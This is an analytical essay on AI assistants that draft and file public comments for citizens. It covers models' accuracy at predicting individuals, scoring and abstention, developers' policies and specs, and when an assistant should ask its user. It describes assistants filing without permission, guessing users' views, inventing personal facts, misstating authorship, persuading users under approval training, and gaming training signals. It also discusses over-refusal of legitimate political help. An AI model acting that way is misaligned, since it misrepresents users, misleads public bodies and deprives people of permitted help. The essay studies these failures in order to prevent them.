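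In a public consultation the problem is worse. One comment among 20,000 rarely changes a decision, so almost any comment would meet the definition, even one that reversed the position of the person it spoke for. The definition could rule out such a comment if the outcome included the public record, since most people would care about a record that showed them saying the opposite of what they think. But the experiment measured only agreement with the final statement. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) has a similar limitation. It proposes models that learn absent voters' preferences from their past votes, and evaluates them by whether they spread influence more equally and how rarely they produce a winner that would otherwise have lost.

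Jarrett and colleagues meant their models for simulating debates, and they warn against using them to replace human accountability in real ones.

### Predicting one person's choices

The Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero describes, first published with Grandi and César Hidalgo in 2024, tested individual predictions directly. It used 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, made by 267 volunteers. The researchers fine-tuned models on data from half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly. BERT, an older and simpler model, predicted 50.8%, about the same as chance.

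The models had only a profile of each test volunteer, with details such as age, education and political leaning, and none of the volunteer's own choices, so they were predicting what someone with that profile would choose. They did better for left-wing volunteers than for conservatives or centrists, and better for people with a college education.

The models were more impressive at estimating what the whole group wanted. A random sample of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. But this is little evidence of whether the model could write a letter for any one of the volunteers.

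A digital twin is a model built to answer as one particular person would, and it should do better because it has extensive information about her. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions, and also compared the twins with models that had less information about each person.

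| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so being one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. The personal information raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person, and the gain over a model given only 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation improved but remained weak, and it was lower on political questions.

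The twins stayed too close to the model's default answers, which it produces when given no information about a person. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures, and on average were closer to the default than to the answers of the people they imitated. They were also more willing than those people to pay taxes for better healthcare. An assistant with the same tendency would misstate some users' views to a health department, always by overstating their support for such taxes.

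Better models may fix this, but progress so far has been uneven. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they got from any set-up was 0.232. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models and richer information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed. The twins could reproduce average results while revealing little about which individuals differed from the average.

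The voter predictions by Qi and colleagues illustrate how stereotypes affect a model's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a gap between men's and women's votes about three times as large as the real one. When the researchers told it only a voter's gender, it predicted the same vote for every man and the other vote for every woman.

### What an accuracy score conceals

Suppose 100 people use an assistant to comment on a new bus lane, and 80 of them support it. An assistant that writes "support" for everyone is right 80% of the time without using any information about them. Another assistant might also score 80% by using what each user has told it.

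| | Always writes "support" | Uses what each user has said |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters it gets right, out of 80 | 80 | 66 |
| Opponents it gets right, out of 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Total right | 80 | 80 |
| Support the council sees | 100% | 72% |

The council hears from no opponents when the assistant always writes "support", and from too many when the assistant listens to its users. Both assistants get the same score, but only the second can represent someone who disagrees with the majority. If we average the success rates for supporters and opponents, the first assistant gets 50% and the second gets about 76%.

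Any accuracy figure for an assistant should come with the score of a simple guess that uses no personal information. The models that Qi and colleagues tested predicted about 85% of American votes correctly, but the profiles they were given included each voter's ideology, which is usually enough to guess an American's vote.

Tests on groups have the opposite problem. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* uses survey data from the organisation's Global Dialogues, in which thousands of people around the world discussed the future of AI. A model receives a demographic profile, such as young urban women in the United States, and that group's real answers to several questions. For example, 70% might find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. The model then predicts how the group's answers to an unseen question, perhaps about bonds with chatbots,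 divide among the options. The framework compares the prediction with the real split. It also tests whether the model adapts to new information about a group and predicts equally well for different populations.

This is a sensible way to test a model that a government wants to use for simulating public opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project also offers it as evidence that a model is a reliable proxy for an individual user, but the test can't establish that. A model could predict the 80–20 split on the bus lane perfectly without identifying which people are in the 20. If it then assigned views at random in those proportions, it would be right for only 68 people in 100 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), whereas writing "support" for everyone would be right for 80.

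The organisation describes a more demanding goal, a "Volitional Turing Test", in which a person could not tell her agent's choices from her own. That would test whether the agent represents her as an individual, but the framework doesn't carry it out.

### Letting the assistant abstain

An ordinary accuracy score also encourages an assistant to answer every time, even when it is unsure. Suppose an assistant answers for 100 users and gets 80 right. If it could refer doubtful cases back to the user, it might answer for 70, get 65 right, and ask the other 30. It would make 5 errors instead of 20, but its score would fall from 80% to 65% because the score counts only correct answers out of all 100 users.

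| | Answers for everyone | Refers doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 65 |
| Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Referred to the user | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 80% | 93% |

Suppose one assistant answers for all 100 people and gets 80 right, while a more cautious one answers for 70, gets 65 right and asks the other 30. The first puts 20 people on record with views they don't hold, and the second does this to five. A developer who counted only correct answers would still prefer the first. If the cautious assistant would otherwise have given the same answers as the first, its guesses for the 30 people it asked would have been right only half the time. If all 30 reply, 95 people end up with the right position on record.

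If none of them reply and the assistant leaves the point out, it omits 15 correct statements to avoid 15 false ones. That is still worthwhile if a false statement does more harm than a missing one. How often the assistant should interrupt the user is a separate matter, since answering questions takes her time.

A scoring rule can build this preference into training. The assistant gains 1 point for a correct position, loses k points for a wrong one and gets 0 for asking. If it has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), so it should answer only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 4, that threshold is 80%. The assistant that answers for everyone then scores 80 − 4 × 20 = 0, and the cautious one scores 65 − 4 × 5 = 45.

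An assistant that represents a person needs a way to detect when it is likely to be wrong about her views. Agreement across repeated runs of the model is a very poor test of this. Qi and colleagues ran Claude five times for each voter, and it predicted the same vote every time for more than 99% of them. Since it was wrong about 15% of voters, nearly all its mistakes were repeated in all five runs. A better approach is to check whether anything the user has said bears on the point, and to ask her if nothing does.

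Developers should also report coverage, the share of points on which the assistant takes a position, because an assistant that answered only one easy question in a hundred could have perfect accuracy. They should also check which users' points it leaves out. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. If assistants follow the same pattern, poorer users may face more questions, and those too busy to answer may end up with less complete comments.

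### Why approval is a risky reward

People may approve of an agent that doesn't represent them well, so asking users whether the assistant got them right isn't enough. Asking would be simpler, though, because a developer could collect millions of endorsements with an "approve" button, and Jarrett and colleagues write that any notion of a representative rests most solidly on human endorsement.

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (July 2026), Fell explored this with 12 people in Britain, using household energy, a topic few of them had thought much about. Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description for an agent to follow. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, responded to three scenarios and compared their responses with the agent's. If the two differed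 a lot, the software added the participant's comments to the description and ran the test again. Later, participants and agents separately answered a new set of scenarios.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. The separate answers were much less encouraging. One agent took the same side as its participant throughout, but another took a different side nearly every time. Agents were more likely than people to express strong support or opposition, and they never chose "neither", which people sometimes did.

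In one new scenario, the proposal was to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents had to infer their participants' views. Whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the participant opposed it. The participants worried about needing their car urgently, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the grid.

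Agreement could also come from the person's views moving towards the agent's. One participant wanted a discounted tariff for poorer households to vary by time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would find it hard to change when they used power. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", although it had raised an objection to the participant's idea.

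Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw only a few tests and could repeat them until the results were good. They may have accepted flattering general descriptions as personal insights, as people do with horoscopes, and felt attached to something they had helped to make. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. It had no comparison group whose agents Fell built without their help, so it is unclear how much of the trust came from taking part. People's views on unfamiliar topics also shift from week to week, which would explain some of the mismatches.

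Training a model on user approval carries a fairly clear risk, though Fell didn't do this. Approval rewards an agent equally for learning what the user thinks and for talking her into something else. It also rewards text that sounds wiser or kinder than she is. Over many rounds of training, a model could become very good at writing letters that people are happy to sign but would never have written themselves.

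A developer can reduce this risk by asking the user for her position before she sees a draft, hiding her answer from the model, and rewarding the model for matching it. If she changes her mind after reading the draft, the assistant should file her new position, but the developer should record the change separately and not reward the model for it. The assistant still needs her approval to file, but that approval is weaker evidence that it understood her than a match with her earlier answer.

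### A test suite for civic assistants

Six tests would cover the main ways an assistant can fail its user or the public body. Some already exist, and the rest are proposals.

Researchers already test models on held-out positions by hiding some of a person's answers and asking the model to predict them. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins, allows this for more than 2,000 people. In its first tests, twins reached 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones. People therefore matched their earlier answers about 82% of the time, and a model shouldn't be expected to do better. A proposed civic version would use real planning applications and draft rules, and would score position, reasons and strength of feeling separately. One of Fell's participants opposed an energy scheme because a sick child might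 not be able to get warm. The agent reflected some of that concern by asking for safeguards, but it supported the scheme.

Existing data could also be used to test how well an assistant represents users whose views are unusual for their demographic group, such as a Republican who wants strict limits on carbon emissions. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured whether a twin was more like the real person or a twin built from demographics alone, and found that their twins were much closer to the demographic version. The proposed test would pick out people who disagree with most of their group, give the assistant some of each person's own words, and report its accuracy for these people separately.

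One proposed measure is a planted-gap test. The tester takes a user with known views on 20 points, deletes every trace of her view on one, and asks the assistant for a comment covering all 20. The assistant should ask about the missing point or leave it out. It fails if it states a position on that point, even if it guesses correctly. Other cases should leave the view only in an old message, so that an assistant that asks about everything also fails.

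Another proposed test checks whether the assistant invents personal facts. The assistant gets a complete fictional biography of the user and a request to make the user's letter more moving. Because the biography is complete, any statement about the user's life that a checker can't trace to it is an invention, such as a child with asthma or 30 years on the same street.

A developer could test whether an assistant submits comments without permission by building a mock agency website with a working "submit" button. The user asks for a draft, then stops replying an hour before the deadline. If the assistant files the comment, it fails the test, however good the comment is. In harder versions, the user has permitted a comment on one proposal and a similar proposal opens, or she withdraws her permission halfway through. For civic submissions, this test is also only a suggestion, although researchers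 have audited coding agents for unauthorised actions in much the same way.

The last proposal tests honesty. A mock planning officer emails to ask who wrote an objection. According to the log, the user dictated two reasons, the assistant added a third, and the user approved the text. The assistant can say so or pass the question to the user. Replying "I wrote it myself" would be false, and "An AI generated this" would be misleading because it could lead the officer to dismiss reasons the user gave. If the user has told the assistant not to discuss its role, it can decline to answer, but it still can't lie.

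### Turning failures into training signals

A developer can penalize each of these failures or reward avoiding it, but a model can improve its score on each without representing its user any better.

| Failure | Training signal | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | Reward for matching the user's hidden answer | Guess what most people think |
| Stereotyped view | Extra weight on users who differ from their group | Treat every user as a contrarian |
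| Filled gap | Penalty for a position that nothing in the record supports | Ask about everything, or write too vaguely to take a position |
| Invented personal fact | Penalty for each claim with no source | Hint at the fact, as in "families like mine" |
| Filing without permission | Penalty for any filing without a recorded yes | Press the user for blanket permission at the start |
| False account of authorship | Reward for matching the log | Give a true but evasive reply, such as "these are my own views" |

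If most test users are typical of their group and a few are not, an assistant can't score well by either stereotyping or contrarianism. Vagueness is harder to deal with, because a vague comment contains few checkable mistakes. The developer could ask someone who doesn't know the user what position the comment takes, then compare the answer with the user's own view.

An assistant can also use leading questions to get around the penalty for filling gaps, a risk already present in Habermolt's interviews. The developer therefore has to score the questions as well as the letter. One way is to put the same point to similar users in two opposite wordings and check whether the wording changes their answers.

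Jarrett and colleagues trained their models to imitate real critiques and suggest that later work could train directly for equal outcomes. That could backfire for a civic assistant. If a procedure ignores minority views, training for equal outcomes doesn't reward the model for expressing them, and the easiest way to earn the reward is to agree politely with the draft. Imitation can also teach a model to agree politely, since polite agreement is probably common in the training data. This may be why the small model dropped the warning about the wealth tax.

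A good score on a test means less once the developer has trained the assistant on it. Developers should keep some tests out of training and build new ones from proposals that public bodies published after the model was finished. They can also check real use with a random sample of users, as Habermolt could, but the assistant should ask for each user's position on one point before showing them the draft. If 400 users answered and the draft was wrong for 20 of them, the true error rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%, as long as the people who answered were typical of those who didn't.

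## What developers tell their assistants to do, and what they test

AI companies publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a product, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A constitution or model specification describes how the model itself should behave, and the company trains the model to follow it. The two can differ, so a model may write a letter that the usage policy forbids, or refuse one that the policy allows.

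### Anthropic's retreat from a general ban

Suppose a care worker wants to tell her state's utility regulator that she opposes a rise in electricity prices. She explains her reasons to Claude, Anthropic's model, and asks it to write a letter that she plans to send herself.

She would have broken Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which banned lobbying to influence regulatory agencies and described lobbying as including "direct communication with officials". Another clause banned advocating for a political "issue or position". The policy made no exception for someone writing on her own behalf, though Anthropic may have had only professional lobbyists in mind.

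Anthropic narrowed its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content from 15 September 2025. The company explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it had imposed the ban because nobody knew how AI-generated material might affect democracy. It still took that risk seriously, but users had reported that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The narrower ban was to cover uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

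Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* allows the care worker's letter. It bans automated messages to public officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin", so the ban doesn't cover a single letter, or even a thousand messages that disclose their origin. Other clauses ban impersonating real people to attribute content to them falsely, misleading others about how many people hold a view, and building tools for such campaigns. Customers also may not hide who sponsored a message meant to influence officials, a rule that SB 1159 lacks.

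The policy doesn't explain whether not mentioning AI counts as concealing it. Its list of banned frauds includes submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". Read literally, this might require the care worker to credit Claude in her letter. But the 2024 policy had a ban on academic dishonesty in the same place, so Anthropic is probably still thinking of essays and articles.

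"At scale" has no number either. As with SB 1159's limit on volume, many residents could each stay within it and still flood a council together. Anthropic could at least notice this more easily than a city clerk could, because the requests all pass through its systems.

Anthropic's policy requires consumer-facing agents to tell the "external users" they communicate with that they are AI. A planning officer who exchanges emails with an assistant might not count as a user, but the policy separately bans using fake personas to convince people that they are dealing with a human.

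Anthropic is stricter about legal documents. If someone uses Claude to prepare one for an individual to sign or file, a qualified person must review it first. An ordinary comment probably doesn't count as a legal document, but a formal appeal against a planning decision might. If so, a resident who used an assistant because she couldn't afford a lawyer would still need one to review her appeal.

### OpenAI's ban on lobbying

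Anthropic dropped the word "lobbying", but OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying" and election interference, along with impersonation and deceit. OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The care worker's letter doesn't fit that definition. But the article doesn't define lobbying, which in everyday English can mean any attempt to sway an official.

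She is probably safe. US federal lobbying law mainly covers people paid to represent a client, and it doesn't count a written comment in a public proceeding as a lobbying contact. OpenAI's article also allows people to use the company's tools to draft remarks that a person will deliver, which would include testimony at a hearing. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes an earlier explanation from the company that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". That explanation was about campaigning, though, and a cautious model could still refuse to help her.

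OpenAI's early enforcement also targeted a business selling a service to others. In 2023 it objected to how a Washington company was advertising its technology for political use, the first known case of OpenAI policing another firm's advertising, according to Futurism's *This is what it took?*.

The table applies the wording of each policy to four requests.

| Request | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic now | OpenAI now |
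|---|---|---|---|
| A resident wants one letter to a regulator in her own name | Banned | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A tenants' group sends 5,000 letters that its members approved, all labelled as AI-written | Banned | Probably allowed | Probably banned as lobbying |
| A company pays for 5,000 letters and hides its role | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Someone sends a letter in the name of a person who never agreed | Banned | Banned | Banned |

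OpenAI also bans automating high-stakes actions without human review, and it lists "submissions" among them. The rule covers steps that materially affect someone's rights or other important interests in areas such as housing, migration and essential government services. An assistant that filed objections to housing schemes without anyone reviewing them might break it. But the reviewer doesn't have to be the user, so a campaign could have an employee glance at each objection without showing it to the resident named on it.

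### How the models should handle gaps and filing

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, has rules closer to those of agency law. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Like a consultant working under a contract, the assistant may act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. It should prefer reversible steps, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be hard to reverse and needs extra care.

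Filing a public comment is at least as hard to undo, so an assistant following these principles would normally leave the completed form for the user to submit. The word "implicitly" is the weak point, because an assistant might take a winter of complaints about electricity bills as agreement to file an objection, even though they would not count as agreement under the law of agency.

Gaps in the user's instructions are a bigger difficulty. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents with incomplete instructions to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is sensible for a coding agent naming a file or an assistant looking up a docket number. But if the electricity proposal would also raise the fixed monthly charge, the care worker's view of that charge isn't a detail, and an assistant that supplied that view itself would be gap-filling.

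OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. A new subsection describes how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of a person's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For a civic assistant, this could help or harm. An assistant that remembers the user mentioning her disabled brother's heating costs could ask whether to include them, but it might also become confident enough to guess instead of asking.

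The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An agent faces a difficult case when its user's instructions leave a gap and a deadline is approaching.

One of the Spec's high-level commitments in October 2025 was that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". Flooding a docket with machine-written comments could erode participation, but so could refusing to help people who have something to tell their regulator.

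Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If someone asks for help with the flow of an essay, Claude shouldn't change what it argues. If someone asks it to fix one bug, it should point out others without necessarily fixing them. By analogy, it should tell the care worker about the monthly charge and let her decide whether to mention it. Claude may also object to a user's choice but should respect decisions within her own life, much as an assistant can argue with its user in private and still represent her faithfully in public.

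The constitution sets a higher standard of honesty for Claude than many people set for themselves. The reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people must be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". This need not stop Claude from drafting a one-sided letter for the care worker, because she will sign it as her own statement. But if the regulator writes back and Claude answers, Claude is making its own statements, including any about who wrote the original letter.

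Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules are better where mistakes are severe or judgment may be unreliable. Both reasons seem to support a rule requiring approval before filing, since a false comment is hard to withdraw and models predict individuals' views poorly.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is the most explicit about stopping. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that code, an assistant told to get approval before filing would let a midnight deadline pass if its user had gone to bed without approving it. Microsoft's AI division published the 37-page draft in September 2026 and asked the public for comments. The division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft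 Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft means it to guide development from 2027.

### What the published tests measure

Written rules are only a statement of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, checked 16 models from six developers against written rules of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some of them, including the one against political manipulation. All these models are old now, and the two scores can't be fairly compared because each model was tested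 against its own developer's rules.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April before the American midterms, gives more specific results. The company reports giving its models 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content or civic engagement resources. The appropriate response was to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time, the latter equivalent to one mistake in 600 requests.

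Including legitimate requests was a good decision, because a model that refused everything political would have scored only 50%. The perfect score warrants some caution, because even if real requests resembled the test prompts, 600 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 200.

The models did less well in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated people trying to set up an influence operation step by step, with fake personas, invented content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. These figures are probably more relevant to false attribution than the near-perfect ones, because someone who wanted 20,000 forged emails would make smaller requests first. He might ask for one sample letter, then for the same letter written as if by a retired teacher, then for help merging it with a list of names.

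Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person prompting each step. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When it removed the safeguards to see what the models could do, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic has released more capable models since April, so that judgment may be out of date.

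These tests check whether a model refuses abusive requests and helps with legitimate ones. They don't measure whether it represents the user's views accurately, fills gaps in what the user said, or gets consent before filing. If Claude turned the care worker's qualified objection into an unqualified one, it would still pass the test as Anthropic describes it, because it complied with a legitimate request. Something like a planted-gap test would be needed to catch a letter that answered points she had never raised.

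Anthropic also runs a slightly more relevant evaluation, which checks whether Claude treats prompts from across the political spectrum with equal depth and quality. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. This matters because the care worker and a shareholder in the power company should both get a good letter. But a model could write equally well for both and still exaggerate their views. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions an evaluation of political bias that tests whether the company's models stay objective, but an objective model can also misreport its user's views.

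### Whether assistants should refuse all political submissions

A developer could avoid most of these problems by having its assistant refuse to write anything meant to influence a public body. The main argument for this is that the model can apply such a rule from the request alone, while a ban on deception depends on facts it can't check. The model sees only the conversation, so it can't tell whether the care worker exists or whether her letter will go out under 5,000 names. Concealment and false attribution usually happen after the text has left the chat.

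OpenAI gives another reason for its own, narrower limits on campaigning, saying they allow the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI". A refusal would also remove any suspicion that a company was slanting letters about its own regulation.

The reply is that refusal takes help away from the people who need it most. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". The power company has lawyers and economists to write its filing whether or not Claude helps. The care worker may have only an hour after a night shift, and English may be her second language. If Claude refuses people like her, the regulator will hear mainly from those who could already make their case. OpenAI itself argues that AI can widen civic participation across languages, education levels and backgrounds.

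Refusal would also do little to stop fraud. The firms behind the fake net neutrality comments produced them without language models, and a campaign today could use an open model with no such rule or describe its letters as fiction. The care worker would be the easiest person to refuse because she states honestly what her letter is for. The boundary would be hard to draw because reporting a broken streetlight, applying for a disabled parking bay and objecting to a parking scheme are all attempts to get a public body to do something.

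Neither company offers figures for how much good the help does. Anthropic's announcement relies on what users told it, and OpenAI's claim about access is general. But someone who struggles to write a formal letter may also struggle to check one. One Habermolt user couldn't follow the prose her agent had written. An assistant that helps such a user has to keep the letter in words she would use, or explain it to her in her own language before she approves it.

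There is a much stronger case for having an assistant refuse to file text unattended than for having it refuse to draft. Most of the benefit to the care worker comes from the draft, while most of the danger of high volume and false attribution comes from sending text that nobody named on it has read. A developer could let its assistant draft submissions to any public body about anything lawful, and fill in forms for a user whose disability makes them difficult, but have it refuse to submit anything until the user has approved the text.

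## One request worked through: fill the gap, ask, or decline

In this invented case, a tenant tells her assistant, "Comment on the gas-heater rule for me." The assistant knows from earlier conversations that she worries about her bills and that her son has asthma. She has never mentioned the rule before, so the assistant doesn't know whether she supports it.

The rule is invented too, but closely follows a real one in the San Francisco Bay Area. From 2028, anyone replacing a gas water heater would have to install one that emits no nitrogen oxides, which in practice means electric. Nobody would have to replace a heater that still works. The real rule, described on the Bay Area Air District's *Building Appliances* page, exempts some low-income property owners, but a tenant usually doesn't choose or buy the heater.

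The assistant could write a convincing letter of support based on her son's asthma, or an equally convincing objection based on her bills. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog, and according to SPUR's *Recommendations for flexibility amendments to Rule 9-6* (2026), a letter from groups that support the rule, there would be 15,000 fewer asthma attacks a year if the region's buildings stopped emitting these gases. The California Apartment Association, which represents landlords, cites the district's estimate that a standard electric heat-pump heater costs about $3,500 more to install than a gas one. Her landlord would pay the difference and might try to recover it through the rent.

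### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the assistant's guess about her view is right, L the loss if it puts a false view on record, and c the cost to her of answering a question. Filling the gap silently has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If her answer settles the matter, asking costs only c. The assistant should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose she would give up an hour to keep a false opinion out of the public file, and answering the agent's question would take her two minutes. Then L is 60 minutes and c is 2 minutes, so the agent is justified in filling the gap without asking only if p exceeds 1 − 2/60, or about 0.967.

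Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information, meaning how much the answer should improve the decision. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents estimate it before each question, and compared them with agents that asked questions until they reached a fixed confidence level or had asked a set number. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A confidence level high enough for choosing a T-shirt may be far too low for a public comment, because L is different.

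L also depends on how easily the user can fix a mistake. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that asking first often has no benefit when a user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. A civic submission is hard to take back, and the Bay Area district posts the comments it receives, so the tenant's landlord could read hers. Part of the loss falls on other people, such as a neighbour who wants the rule to pass because her child has asthma. The tenant can't waive that part by telling her assistant not to worry about mistakes.

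Her answer might misstate her view, though. *CAPTURE* (2026) models questions that sometimes get a wrong answer. If hers were wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking would be 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 5, and filling the gap would be justified once p exceeded about 0.917. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) also notes that the same person may answer a question differently on different days. But a comment that reports what she said on Tuesday is at least an accurate account of what she said, while a wrong guess by the assistant is not, so 0.917 is probably too low a threshold for filling the gap.

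### How sure the assistant can be

People fall short of 0.967 even when they guess the wishes of someone they live with. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 older people in Switzerland what their partners wanted at the end of life. Between 35% and 81% answered correctly, depending on the question, yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. An earlier review found that people who decide for patients were wrong about 32% of the time, often because they assumed the patient wanted what they would want themselves. A preference about water heaters may be easier to guess than one about resuscitation, but the tenant's assistant has much less to go on than a spouse.

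Models are overconfident too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six recent models on judging a writer's age, and for five of them, stated confidence did not predict whether the answer was right. The table shows how such errors would affect the tenant's case, where asking a question carries a penalty of 2.

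| Basis for the guess | p | Expected loss from filling |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant estimates 0.97 and is right about that | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| The assistant estimates 0.97 but is overconfident by 9 points | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| The assistant is as accurate as people deciding for patients | 0.68 | 19.2 |
| The assistant might as well toss a coin | 0.50 | 30.0 |

Filling the gap is justified only in the first row, and only barely. The tenant's case has one fact pointing each way, so it is close to the last row.

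### Errors that add up

A wrong guess about one tenant hardly affects the outcome of a rulemaking. But assistants tend to drift towards their model's default position, so their wrong guesses may be biased in the same direction.

Suppose 10,000 people comment through assistants and are evenly split on the rule. The assistants know the views of 6,000 of them, who divide 3,000 to 3,000. They fill in a view for the other 4,000, who are also evenly split, and write "support" for 70% of them. That adds 2,800 supporters and 1,200 opponents, so the district receives 5,800 comments in favour and 4,200 against. If f is the share of users whose view the assistants fill in and d is the share of those views that are "support", recorded support is

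$$0.5+f(d-0.5)=0.5+0.4\times0.2=0.58$$

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so a million users would also produce 58%. More comments would reduce only the random variation, from about one percentage point either way with 10,000 to a tenth of a point with a million, which would make the wrong figure look more certain.

At least 800 opponents of the rule are now on record as supporters, so at most 80% of the guesses are right, well below the threshold for filling the gap. Because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total, as many as 3,200 people could be misrepresented.

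The digital twins built by Peng and colleagues had this problem. Each study had about 700 people and their twins on average, but the twins' mean answer was only about as close to the real mean as the mean of a random sample of ten people would have been. Using several companies' models might not help much. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, notes that separately trained models often give strikingly similar responses, though whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models.

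If the assistants asked instead and half of the 4,000 replied, the district would receive 8,000 comments. The comments would divide about evenly if the people who replied held much the same views as those who didn't.

### Whether the assistant will ask

Models often don't ask for clarification even when they can tell that a request is unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always did so without seeking clarification, and even the models that sought it most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less when given background documents. The tenant's assistant will have the whole proposal and its notes about her, so it may not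 ask her anything.

Those models were old; the newest were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) tested five models, which asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of prompts with a key detail missing. The two tests differ too much to show whether models have improved, but these five still answered about two-thirds of the time. More reasoning may not fix this, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Some models also ask when they don't need to. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any.

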